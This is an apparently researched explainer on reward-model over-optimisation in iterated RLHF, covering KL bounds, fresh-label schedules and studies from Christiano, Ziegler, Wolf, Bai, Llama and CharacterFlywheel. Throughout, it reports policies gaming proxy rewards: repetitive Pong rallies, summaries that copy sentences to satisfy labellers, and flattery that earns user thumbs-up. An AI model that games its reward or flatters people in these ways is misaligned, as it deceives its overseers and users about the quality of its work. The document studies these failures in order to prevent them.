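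They also built a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but had small gaps between its scores, giving it a variance of 0.111. Training on this model raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one proxy raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself, whose variance was only 0.256. Proxies lost this advantage in longer runs, where the gold reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall.

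Comparisons between the policy's own responses raised both the variance and the accuracy on those responses, so we can't tell from the mixtures how much each contributed. The experiment also used pairs from the initial policy only, without any relabelling during training. Even so, it supports part of the case for local accuracy, because a reward model that is less accurate on general data can be better to train against.

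Local accuracy is not quite enough, though, because the reward model also has to give clearly different scores to the responses that the policy is choosing between. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model can do this well for one policy but not for another. In iterated RLHF, this could happen between rounds. If the first round teaches a policy to be polite in every answer, a reward model that mainly scores politeness will give all of the policy's later answers about the same score. People comparing the new answers would have to judge them on something else, such as correctness, and a reward model trained on those comparisons could learn to score the answers on that basis.

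### How much a larger step can lose

Let p be the data-collection policy, whose responses people labelled, and q the policy after some training against the resulting reward model. The change in true reward from p to q equals the change in proxy reward minus the change in average error:

$$\text{true gain} = \text{proxy gain} - \left(\mathbb{E}_q[e] - \mathbb{E}_p[e]\right)$$

A limit on the last term therefore gives a guaranteed minimum for the true gain. Such a limit follows from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. That formula says how much average reward any policy can reach at a given KL cost. The reward in it can be any function, including the reward model's error. With the error in place of the reward, and p in place of the base model, it gives

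$$\mathbb{E}_q[e] \;\leq\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) + \beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{e(y)/\beta}\right]$$

for any positive number β, which here is only a device in the proof.

The next step needs an assumption about how often large errors occur. Suppose the error is sub-Gaussian with scale s under p, which means roughly that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The formal condition is that, for every β, the logarithm on the right is at most $\mathbb{E}_p[e]/\beta + s^2/(2\beta^2)$. Substituting this in gives

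$$\mathbb{E}_q[e] - \mathbb{E}_p[e] \;\leq\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) + \frac{s^2}{2\beta}$$

The right-hand side is smallest when β equals s divided by the square root of twice the KL divergence. With that value, the two terms are equal and add up to $s\sqrt{2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)}$, so

$$\text{true gain} \;\geq\; \text{proxy gain} - s\sqrt{2\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)}$$

If s is 0.5 points and the policy moves 0.02 nats, errors can account for at most 0.1 points of the proxy gain. If the proxy gain is 0.2 points, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.1.

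This bound alone gives no reason to prefer small steps. When the proxy scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best possible proxy gain is the square root of twice the KL divergence, which is 0.2 points at 0.02 nats and 2 points at 2 nats. The possible loss grows at the same rate, from 0.1 to 1, so the bound guarantees half of the proxy gain in both cases.

The argument for small steps depends on the tail of the error distribution. In the earlier example, a fault affects one response in 10,000, with an error of 10 points there and none elsewhere. The standard deviation of this error is only 0.1, but the smallest scale s that satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition is about 2.3, because the condition must also cover the rare large error. A step of 0.02 nats can raise the share of faulty responses to at most about 0.6%, which inflates the average score by 0.06 points.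 A step of 4 nats can raise it to about half, which inflates the average by 5 points. The KL divergence is then 200 times larger and the inflation about 80 times larger. If the error were normally distributed, the inflation could grow by a factor of only 14. Short steps therefore protect against rare, severe errors much better than the bound with a single value of s suggests.

The bound fails if the errors have heavy tails of the kind that Kwa and colleagues studied, because no finite s then exists. It also fails if q can produce responses that p cannot, because the KL divergence is then infinite.

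In practice, the harder problem is that nobody knows s. A sample of 2,000 labelled responses has an 82% chance of containing none of the faulty kind, in which case the reward model would appear to make no errors on it. The developer therefore can't use labels collected before a step to establish that the step is safe, and has to take a step small enough to recover from, then collect new labels to see what happened.

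The KL divergence in the bound must also be measured from the policy whose responses people labelled. PPO limits each update but does not control this divergence.

### Coverage around a reference policy

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) reach a related result for a reward model that never gets new labels. They compare PPO-style training with DPO. The word "online" in the title refers to fresh samples.

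Song and colleagues analyse RLHF using coverage, the largest factor by which a trained policy can multiply the probability that the base model gives to any response. Global coverage requires this factor to be limited for every possible policy, while local coverage requires a limit only for policies within a certain KL distance of the base model. They prove that RLHF needs only local coverage. If the reward model's scores are bounded, the KL penalty keeps the trained policy within a fixed distance of the base model. The trained policy's shortfall from the best policy is then at most proportional to the local coverage factor multiplied by the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's responses. As with the gradient, an error that is the same for every response to a prompt makes no difference.

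DPO has no such guarantee unless coverage is global. In the paper's counterexample, as in the earlier example of DPO, nobody has judged the third of three possible responses, and here the base model never gives it. Suppose β is 0.1 and DPO's implicit rewards for the first two responses are each only 0.01 points too low. The policy then gives those two responses only about 90.5% of the time, and the remaining 9.5% goes to the third. The KL term makes the objective minus infinity, even if the third response is perfectly good.

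A method that samples from the policy and penalises KL on those samples will heavily penalise such a response as soon as it appears. Song and colleagues added this penalty to DPO, using unlabelled samples from the current policy to estimate the KL divergence. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the Reddit summarisation data, the win rate as judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49 nats. New samples can therefore help even when they are unlabelled, by keeping the policy closer to the kind of responses that were labelled.

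But 49 nats is a very long way from the base model, and the region that counts as "local" in the theorem can also be large. If scores lie between −1 and 1 and β is 0.1, the guaranteed limit on distance is 20 nats. Even a tight KL limit permits large changes to rare responses, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. Within 0.1 nats, a response that the trained policy gives 1% of the time can be some 22,000 times as likely as it was before training. Song and colleagues simply assume that the coverage factor is reasonably small. The theorem shows that a reward model doesn't have to be right about everything, but the region where it must be right could still be very large. One way to make that region smaller is to label the current policy's responses at intervals and measure distance from that policy.

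### An exploit has to become common

An exploit that noticeably raises the average proxy reward is usually common enough for labellers to see. If an exploit appears in one of every 10,000 responses and the reward model overrates it by 10 points, it adds only 0.001 points to the average. To add half a point, it would have to make up about one response in twenty, and labellers reading a sample of the policy's responses would then see it repeatedly.

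Suppose that in each round people label 2,000 responses in 1,000 randomly matched pairs, and that training then multiplies the odds of the exploit by some factor before the next round. The table gives expected numbers.

| Factor by which training multiplies the odds | Share of responses with the exploit | Exploits among 2,000 labelled responses | Pairs with exactly one exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
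| 1 | 0.01% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 10 | 10 |
| 500 | 4.8% | 95 | 91 |
| 5,000 | 33% | 667 | 444 |
| 250,000 | 96% | 1,923 | 74 |

Before training, the exploit will probably not appear in the labelled sample, so the reward model has no way to learn about it. After a step that multiplies the odds by 500, it appears about 95 times. In about 91 pairs, people compare it with an ordinary response and can mark it down. The next reward model can learn from those comparisons that the exploit deserves a low score. The policy has moved only about 0.25 nats by this point. If the exploit's true reward is 2 points lower than an ordinary response's, it has reduced the average true reward by about 0.1 points, which improvements elsewhere could easily outweigh.

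A second step of the same size without new labels would multiply the odds by 500 again, or 250,000 in total, and the policy would produce the exploit 96% of the time. A developer could still notice the problem and repair it, but the round of training would have been wasted. New labels would also be less useful, because most comparisons would be between two responses that both contain the exploit, and these don't show how it should score relative to ordinary responses. Developers can avoid this by pairing current responses with those of earlier policies. Stiennon and colleagues sent their labellers summaries from a variety of policies, so their data could include such contrasts.

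The more the reward model overrates the exploit, the stricter the limit on each step has to be. If training reaches the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β and reference p, a 10-point lead in reward multiplies the exploit's odds by 500 when β is about 1.6. At β = 0.1, the exploit would take over almost completely in one round. Nobody knows in advance how large the worst error is, so the argument depends on short rounds or a heavy penalty within each round.

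### A precedent in imitation learning

Robotics researchers had a similar problem earlier, when they trained programs to copy an expert such as a human driver. If a program learns only from the expert's own driving, its training data shows the road from the middle of the lane. When the program makes a small mistake and drifts toward the kerb, it is in a situation the expert never demonstrated, so it is more likely to make another mistake and drift further.

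The errors add up quickly. Suppose the program makes a mistake in 1% of the situations the expert would meet, and never recovers after its first mistake. Over 100 steps, it will take the wrong action about 37 times on average. A program that errs in 1% of the situations it meets itself, including those its own mistakes lead to, will take the wrong action only once on average over the same 100 steps.

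DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is a method that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011 to get the second kind of accuracy. The current program drives, and the expert records the right action for each situation the program reached. The developer adds these labels to the earlier ones, retrains the program on all of them, and repeats the cycle. With enough rounds, and a program that can fit the combined data well, the total number of mistakes grows in proportion to the length of the task, whereas without the new labels it can grow with the square of the length. The program only has to handle the situations its own driving leads to, rather than every possible situation on the road.

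Iterated RLHF applies the same remedy, and Stiennon and colleagues likewise kept the old labels when they retrained. But DAgger's guarantee doesn't carry over directly. DAgger trains a program to match the expert's labels, so its objective doesn't favour situations where the program is wrong. In RLHF, the policy maximises the score of a model trained on the labels, which favours responses that the model scores too highly. A DAgger expert also supplies the right action, whereas a human labeller comparing two responses indicates only which is better, and both may be bad.

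### What has to be true

The argument for local accuracy holds only under certain conditions, and a developer can satisfy some of them while failing others.

- The steps have to be small, as measured from the policy whose responses people labelled. In the example above, the difference between a useful warning and a wasted round was the difference between a 500-fold and a 250,000-fold change in the odds.
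- New labels have to reach the reward model before the policy takes its next step. If training continues while people are still labelling, the finished labels describe a policy that no longer exists. The batch also has to be large enough to contain the exploit several times, and the reward model has to be able to generalise from those cases.
- The labels have to be correct, because retraining can't make the reward model more accurate than the labellers. If people like the exploit, for example because it is a confident answer whose mistake they can't see, then 91 comparisons will teach the next reward model to score it even more highly.
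- The errors that occur between one round of labels and the next have to be tolerable. A policy that gives a padded or odd answer in 5% of its training responses does little damage, but the same frequency would be unacceptable for an action that nobody can undo. Gleave and colleagues illustrate the difference with a self-driving car whose reward model gives 1 point for reaching the destination, 3 for circling the block whenever it sees certain stickers on road signs, and −10 for crashing. A car trained on those rewards would sometimes waste its passengers' time, and the developer could correct that in the next round. If the reward model had instead overrated crashing, the correction would come too late for whoever was in the car.

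## Does retraining on fresh feedback reduce over-optimisation in experiments?

In experiments so far, retraining the reward model on new labels has reduced over-optimisation but not eliminated it. Most of these experiments used small models, and nearly all used labels from a program or another model instead of from humans.

### Early comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the score. People watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one in which better things happened. A reward predictor learned from their choices. Throughout training, the system sent people new pairs of clips showing the agent's latest behaviour.

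Christiano and colleagues also trained a predictor only on comparisons from the start of training, to test whether the timing of the labels mattered. A program compared the clips by their true score. Agents trained on this predictor did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. The team concluded that the predictor had captured only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong misses most balls, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and very few winning shots.

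A Pong agent starts from random play, so nearly everything it learns makes its play less like the clips that the program compared. A language model starts out writing fluent text, and a KL penalty usually keeps it close to that starting point, so early labels should stay useful for longer.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tested this with human labellers and a 774-million-parameter GPT-2. In the online version of the experiment, people labelled the current policy's samples throughout the run, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times, each time on all the labels so far. In the offline version, people labelled only the initial model's samples. Both versions used the same number of labels.

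Collecting labels online made no difference on two style tasks, which asked for a cheerful or a vivid continuation of a fiction passage. With 5,000 labels each, judges preferred the online policy's text to the offline policy's 50% of the time on the first task and 52% on the second. On summarisation, with 60,000 labels each, they preferred the online policy's summaries for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The Reddit figure is from the paper's results table; its introduction gives 71%.) The offline policy's summaries were often inaccurate.

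The summarisation result is less certain than it looks because it compares single training runs, which varied a lot. On the Reddit posts, an online policy trained with 30,000 labels beat one trained with 60,000 labels 60% of the time, though having fewer labels should, if anything, have made it worse. Chance could therefore explain much of a 64% win rate. The same result on the news articles adds some support.

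The difference between the tasks fits the argument for local accuracy. The reward model needed few labels to recognise a cheerful tone, since 20,000 labels worked no better than 5,000. It could presumably recognise that tone just as well in the trained policy's text. Judging a summary requires checking it against the post, and a reward model that learned to do this from the initial model's summaries may not judge the mistakes of a different policy correctly.

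### Four rounds against a gold model

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) is the most detailed study of repeated retraining. Its policy had 410 million parameters and answered general instructions. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model compared pairs of the policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. A 70-million-parameter reward model learned from these comparisons, and PPO trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. The resulting policy generated the answers for the next round's comparisons. Most versions ran for four rounds with eight random seeds, and some also used a 160-million-parameter reward model.

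The KL penalty's coefficient was only 0.0001, so the penalty for moving 200 nats from the base model was 0.02 points. The study therefore shows what retraining can do with almost no KL penalty. It doesn't test the cautious procedure that follows from the argument for local accuracy, which is to collect new labels after the policy moves a fraction of a nat.

The best version kept the labels from all rounds and restarted the policy from the base model each time. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats, while in the fourth it stayed positive over the same range. Gains were small after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

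This slowdown occurred partly because the second round doubled the number of labels, while the fourth increased it by only a third.

The improvement could also have come from having more labels rather than fresher ones. A version that used only the newest 1,000 labels in each round helps to separate the two. It also did much better in the fourth round than in the first and avoided the collapse. Both rounds used the same number of labels and started from the same base model, so the main difference was which policy had written the labelled answers. This is the study's best evidence that fresh labels reduce over-optimisation, although this version had only four seeds. The study didn't include a version with 4,000 labels on the base model's answers, which would have shown how much extra labels can do on their own.

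One thousand comparisons is also a very small starting dataset, below the threshold of about 2,000 that Gao and colleagues found. The threshold may differ for other models, but a poor first reward model leaves a lot of room for improvement. A developer who starts with 100,000 comparisons might gain less from the second round.

Average scores can hide differences between the proxy and gold scores of the highest-scoring answers, which matter most in PPO. Wolf and colleagues therefore rescaled both sets of scores to the same mean and variance and measured how far apart their distributions were. The distributions moved closer together as the policy's answers came to resemble the labelled ones, then moved apart again as training continued. One would expect this if a reward model is accurate mainly near its training data. The measure is rough, though, because it doesn't compare the two scores of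 each answer, so two reward models could rank the answers in opposite orders and still have identical score distributions.

More rounds might not close the remaining gap. Ideally, the cycle would reach a stable point, where retraining on the new policy's outputs produces the same reward model. Wolf and colleagues cite conditions that guarantee steady progress toward such a point. RLHF generally fails one of them, which is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. According to the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, raising one response's score by 0.001 points makes it about 1% more likely relative to the others at β = 0.1, but 22,000 times more likely at β = 0.0001. PPO doesn't reach that best policy in 6,000 steps, so the real change is smaller, but a stronger penalty should still make the cycle more stable.

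### Why old labels still help

Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the training data for each reward model. They used only the newest labels, all the labels so far, or a sample from all rounds that was no larger than one round's labels. Using all the labels worked best, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats from the base model. The sample from all rounds did only slightly better than the newest labels alone, so most of the benefit of keeping old labels seems to have come from having more labels.

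These results suggest that it would be a mistake to throw away labels on responses the policy no longer gives, even if the reward model only has to be accurate near the current policy. Those older labels can help make it accurate there. For example, a comparison between two old answers can teach a reward model to recognise a wrong date, and it can then mark down wrong dates in new answers.

Old labels also matter when the policy restarts from the base model in each round. The policy first writes answers like those that people or the gold model labelled earlier, and later writes answers like those the newest labels cover. A reward model trained only on the newest labels may therefore guide the policy poorly at the start of each round.

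Old labels can also stop old exploits from returning. Suppose raters in the second round mark down summaries that end with a plea for help, and the policy stops writing them. The third round's comparisons then contain no pleas, so a reward model trained only on that round has no evidence that pleas are bad and might score them highly again.

A developer could keep the old reward models instead of the old labels. Wolf and colleagues tried combining the reward models from all rounds by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging their parameters. With the smaller reward models, averaging the scores or the parameters did not clearly improve on using the newest model alone. With the larger ones, averaging the scores or taking the lowest did nearly as well by the fourth round as keeping all the labels. However, both methods require running every reward model on every response.

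Old labels can make a reward model less accurate on new responses when the model is too simple to fit both old and new ones. In the earlier answer-length example, quality rises up to 200 words and then falls, but the reward model is a straight line. If it learns only from comparisons between 200-word and 300-word answers, it slopes downward, which is correct for a policy that writes answers of that length. Adding many old comparisons between shorter answers can make the line slope upward again. A reward model that can represent a curve can learn from both sets.

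*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes this point more generally. Even with unlimited labels on the base model's responses, a reward model that can't represent human preferences exactly will learn the best fit to those responses, which is usually not the best fit to the current policy's responses. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues used a small network that predicted reward from screen images. They dealt with the problem by keeping only the last 3,000 labels, so that new labels would have enough influence on the predictor. In Wolf's study, even the 70-million-parameter reward model did better with all the labels, so at 4,000 comparisons, too little data was probably a bigger problem than network size.

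### Can a policy recover?

In Wolf's experiments, the model that each round's policy started from mattered as much as the labels. Restarting from the base model was the safest choice. Policies that continued from the previous round's policy over-optimised in both of the first two rounds, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. With labels sampled the same way, policies that restarted from the base model improved in every round.

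As a compromise, the team also started each round from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final policy parameters. On average, these policies improved steadily, especially with the larger reward model, but the runs that had over-optimised most severely did not recover.

Wolf and colleagues think continued training had made the policy's answers too uniform. If a policy gives almost the same bad answer every time, the scores hardly differ, so PPO has little to learn from even when a new reward model scores that answer correctly. Good labels may therefore not help if they are collected after the answers have become this uniform.

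This gives some support to Gleave's worry that rewarding bad behaviour for a while could teach a policy something that later labels fail to remove. But these policies were optimised very far against each reward model with almost no KL penalty, so the result doesn't show that a policy would fail to recover from a small mistake that labellers caught early. Developers can also detect uniform answers fairly easily and return to an earlier checkpoint. Bad behaviour that appears only in rare situations would be harder to notice, and this experiment didn't test for it.

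Restarting from the base model in each round repeats training that the previous round had already done. The final policy comes from a single PPO run, and the earlier policies only supply answers for labelling. The reward model therefore has to be accurate along the whole route from the base model to the final policy, rather than only near the current policy. This is still a much narrower requirement than global robustness.

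### Gains without new labels

A new round of RLHF usually changes several things at once. The reward model is trained on more labels, the new labels cover different responses, and retraining changes the model's random errors. The KL penalty may also use a new reference policy.

The off-policy correction method, which reweights the original comparisons toward the current policy, changes some of these without adding any labels. Like Wolf's study, its main experiments use a gold model in place of people, and they retrain the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. In principle, each comparison's weight is the pair's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the base model:

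$$w = \frac{\pi(y_1)\,\pi(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}$$

For example, if the current policy is three times as likely as the base model to write one response and twice as likely to write the other, the method gives their comparison a weight of six. It also updates the reference policy for the KL penalty to the current policy. On Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter policy, its summaries beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time after three stages, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO, averaged over three seeds.

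Another experiment, with one seed, shows that much of this gain did not depend on the reward model.

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the KL reference moved forward | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |
| Full method, five stages | 74.9% |

Moving the reference while keeping the same reward model gave about two thirds of the improvement that the full method made in three stages. Moving the reference weakens the penalty, which may have been too strong for ordinary PPO. Weaker penalties did improve PPO, but it still didn't match the full method.

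It is also doubtful whether the weights made much difference. Raw weights of this kind vary enormously, so the language-model experiments capped them at 10 and then raised them to the power 0.001. A comparison that the current policy is a million times less likely to produce then keeps almost 99% of its weight, while one that is a million times more likely gains about 0.2%. Weights that varied more also worked better than ordinary PPO, but they were not consistently better than the nearly equal ones. No version of the experiment retrained the reward model with exactly equal weights, so some of the remaining gain may have come from replacing one reward model's random errors with another's.

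In a much simpler task with two-dimensional actions and a tiny reward model, using the full weights brought the policy close to the best possible one after three stages, while ordinary PPO got stuck. This shows how a change of distribution can cause errors in a reward model that is too simple, and how reweighting can correct them. The evidence that this also happened in the language-model experiments is weaker.

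Comparing one round of RLHF with several requires careful controls. If a developer collects new labels and moves the KL reference at the same time, the policy may improve partly because the penalty became weaker. This can't explain much of the improvement in Wolf's best version, where the policy restarted from the base model and the penalty was close to zero.

### Fresh samples in direct alignment

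DPO can also train on fresh pairs of the current policy's responses, once a person or a model has picked the better one in each pair. *LIONs* (2024) compares this with offline DPO. A policy trained on 10,000 existing comparisons and then for one round on 10,000 fresh pairs did about as well on chat benchmarks as one trained offline on 100,000 comparisons.

That is a large reduction in data, but offline DPO gained little from the extra comparisons. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 100,000 raised its score only from 12.7 to 14.9. A reward model labelled the fresh pairs, so the experiment shows the value of fresh samples but doesn't test the value of fresh human judgements.

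Song and colleagues found that fresh samples can help even when they are unlabelled. But Raychev's experiments showed that fresh samples don't prevent over-optimisation if the judge never changes.

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) develops a theory of offline, online and hybrid methods under a KL penalty. In this theory, an algorithm with a fixed dataset should be pessimistic and avoid responses whose reward is uncertain, while one that can get new labels should be optimistic and try some of them. The paper reports that practical versions of its algorithms beat DPO and RSO, a related method.

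Suppose a reward model scores one response at 4, plus or minus 0.5, and another at 3, plus or minus 2. A pessimistic algorithm compares the lowest plausible scores, 3.5 and 1, and chooses the first response. An optimistic one compares the highest, 4.5 and 5, and chooses the second. If the second response turns out to be bad, its label corrects the reward model. If it turns out to be excellent, the policy has found a response that a pessimistic algorithm would have avoided.

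New labels can therefore correct the reward model where it overrates responses, and can also reveal good responses that a KL penalty or a pessimistic reward model would suppress. In practice, it is hard to measure uncertainty well enough to choose the most useful comparisons. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which their reward predictors disagreed most, and on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

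### What simulated labellers leave out

A gold model always gives the same label to the same pair of responses, whereas human labellers can get tired or misunderstand the instructions. The model can also label a whole round at once.

Christiano and colleagues compared human labels with labels simulated by a program. On the robotics tasks, human labels were between half as efficient and equally efficient. On most of the Atari games, training with human labels worked about as well as training with the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as training with 40% fewer simulated labels. Some contractors worked at uneven rates, which can leave too many labels on one stage of training and too few on another. In the game Qbert, the agent never learned to pass the first level with human feedback, perhaps because the short clips were confusing.

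Human labels sometimes worked better than simulated ones. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom gets any reward. Human labellers tended to give the agent credit for getting closer to overtaking, and it learned faster. Experiments with simulated labels can therefore understate how well human feedback works, as well as overstate it.

Random mistakes are easier to deal with because they tend to cancel out over many labels. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) studied the effects of such noise directly in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Mistakes that most labellers share are a bigger problem, because the reward model just learns them more thoroughly as more labels are collected.

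Ziegler's summarisation experiment had this problem. The policy trained on 60,000 online labels copied whole sentences from its source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. They were instructed to penalise inaccuracy but given no guidance on copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers also used copying as a quick test of accuracy.

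Collecting labels during training made unreliable labelling harder to catch. By the time the labelling company identified an unreliable worker, some of that worker's labels had often already gone into the reward model. For future work, Ziegler and colleagues decided to collect labels in large batches and keep the reward model fixed between batches, which would allow time to check the labels.

An experiment with a gold model can't reveal a failure of this kind, because it treats the gold model's preferences as correct. This matters more over several rounds than in one, because each round brings the proxy closer to the gold model, including any mistakes it makes, and gives the policy more chance to exploit them. The gap between proxy and gold reward would then narrow while the responses moved further from what people want. If Ziegler had replaced the labellers with a gold model that rated copied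 sentences just as highly, the experiment would have recorded the copying as an improvement.

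## How often do developers collect new feedback, and how much is needed?

The developers who have published their schedules collected new human comparisons every week or every few weeks, and trained five to fifteen successive versions of a model on them. The number of comparisons varied much more, from a few thousand a week to about 100,000.

### Weekly updates at Anthropic

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early chat assistant from the AI company Anthropic, with 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers talked to it about any task they liked, and at each turn they picked the more helpful and honest of two responses.

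The team first collected 44,000 of these comparisons on the initial model's responses, then 52,000 on responses chosen by best-of-n, usually with n = 16. In the last stage, which ran for about five weeks, the workers compared responses from policies trained with reinforcement learning, which the team updated roughly once a week. This stage produced 22,000 comparisons, or about 4,400 a week. For each update, the team trained a new model instead of continuing from the previous one, which was also the safest choice in Wolf's simulated study.

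Bai and colleagues made the updates because the reward model became less reliable at high scores. Its predicted probabilities matched the workers' choices well across ordinary pairs of helpful responses. But among pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, its accuracy fell as the threshold rose. They attribute this to the data containing few such responses, good responses being harder to tell apart, and their scores being closer together. New labels on a better policy's outputs mainly address the shortage of data.

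Bai and colleagues trained two policies with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each to test whether the source of the comparisons mattered. One policy used only comparisons of the initial model's responses. The other used about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three stages, and crowdworkers clearly preferred it. This is useful evidence because people supplied the labels and the datasets were the same size. But a third of the mixed dataset came from best-of-n, so the gain can't all be credited to labels on RL-trained policies. Bai and colleagues also suspect that their workers improved over the project, so the newer labels may simply have been better.

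### Llama 2 and Llama 3

*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected 1.4 million human comparisons in 14 weekly batches, an average of about 100,000 a week. Meta trained five successive RLHF versions in that time, so new labels arrived more often than new policies.

Meta gathered comparisons from the latest policy before each new round of tuning because, according to its paper, reward-model accuracy "can quickly degrade" on responses of a new kind. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) also retrains its reward model on the policy's own outputs, and cites answers that grow steadily longer under RLHF as an example of how those outputs change.

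Meta ran six rounds of feedback for Llama 3, each with new comparisons of responses from the latest models (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). It trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, but trained the policy with DPO, mainly on the newest batches. Old comparisons can still help a reward model, as they did in Wolf's study, but with DPO there is little point in adjusting the probabilities of responses the policy no longer gives.

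### A monthly cycle with live users

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of over-optimisation in a deployed product. Between March 2024 and March 2025, Meta trained 15 versions of the models behind user-created chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, at intervals of 12 to 41 days. For each version, annotators compared responses in conversations drawn from internal testing and, after the launch in July 2024, from real users. The paper doesn't report how many comparisons they made.

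The goal was engagement, which Nie and colleagues measured in week-long trials on randomly chosen users. "Breadth" is how regularly people used the characters, and "depth" is how much they used them if they used them at all. They also calculated how often a reward model scored the new version's response above the old version's, separately for users' and internal testers' conversations.

| Version | Reward-model win rate, users (%) | Reward-model win rate, internal (%) | Change in breadth (%) | Change in depth (%) |
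|---|---|---|---|---|
| V11 | 66.5 | 63.7 | +4.5 | +18.2 |
| V12 | 70.7 | 43.7 | +0.1 | −2.9 |
| V13 | 58.8 | 57.3 | +2.1 | +19.4 |
| V14 | 68.1 | 57.3 | +8.8 | +11.2 |
| V15 | 55.7 | 50.3 | +0.4 | +5.0 |

V12 had the highest win rate on users' conversations, but engaged users used it less than the previous version. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised it. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning.

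Their own results don't support that limit very well, because V11 and V14 both exceeded it and were among the most successful versions. The gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning, since it was 27 points for V12 and no more than 11 for the others in the table. But one clear failure is too few to tell how reliable either rule is.

The trial caught V12 because people used it less. It would not have caught a version that kept people talking by flattering them.

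Live users also leave signals that cost nothing to collect, such as a thumbs-up or another message within ten minutes. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict these signals, but decided against using them as rewards in reinforcement learning. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so a policy could earn reward by flattering people (OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT). Users also tended to give the thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, so the predictor learned to favour long answers over questions. They used two of the signals only as extra scores when choosing examples for supervised fine-tuning, and kept annotators' comparisons as the main reward.

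### Signs that new labels are due

The most direct test of whether a reward model needs new feedback is its accuracy on new comparisons of the current policy's responses. Nie and colleagues trained one reward model on data up to 23 September 2024. Its accuracy was 72.5% on that month's batch, 57.2% on the batch of 18 October, 55.8% on November's and 57.5% on December's, so nearly all the loss came in the first 25 days. On annotators' conversations with the characters, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, about the same as random guessing.

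These drops may overstate the problem. The paper doesn't state that the pairs used to test each batch were kept out of training, and if they weren't, the 72.5% is too high. The product was also changing, so the prompts differed as well as the responses.

A reward model's accuracy can also fall when its labels are up to date. Bai and colleagues trained their final reward model on all three stages of their data, but its accuracy on held-out pairs still fell from 74% for the first stage to 70% for the second and 67% for the last, because better responses are harder to rank. To check whether the labels are out of date, a team can retrain the reward model on part of the new batch and test it on the rest. If accuracy recovers, the old labels lacked information that the new ones provide, but if it doesn't, the responses in each pair may just be close in quality.

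The test needs a fair number of labels. For *Llama 2*, Meta held back 1,000 comparisons from each batch, enough to measure accuracy to within about 3 points. It also helps to have several people judge each test pair. When Nie and colleagues tested reward models on labels from one annotator per pair, training seemed to make almost no difference, raising accuracy from 59.0% to at most 60.2%. On pairs where three annotators had agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to about 71%.

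A second warning is disagreement between reward models trained on separate data. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of them. The two models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used to train the policy gave higher scores than the other. This check requires no new labels, but each reward model learns from only half the data, and both can share an error. The data must also be separate. Nie and colleagues used a second reward model of a different design, trained on the same comparisons as the first. It gave V12 a win rate of 66.8%, the highest of the four versions it assessed, so it did not detect the problem.

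KL divergence from the data-collection policy is even easier to measure, because it needs only the two policies' probabilities. If several policies wrote the labelled responses, the reference should be their average. If two policies wrote half each, the divergence from their average exceeds the divergence from the nearer one by at most log 2, or about 0.69 nats. Lambert notes that researchers already watch KL closely during training, and that a very large value can indicate a bug. But KL doesn't show whether the reward model is wrong about the new responses, so a team has to learn from earlier rounds how far its policy can move before the reward model's accuracy falls.

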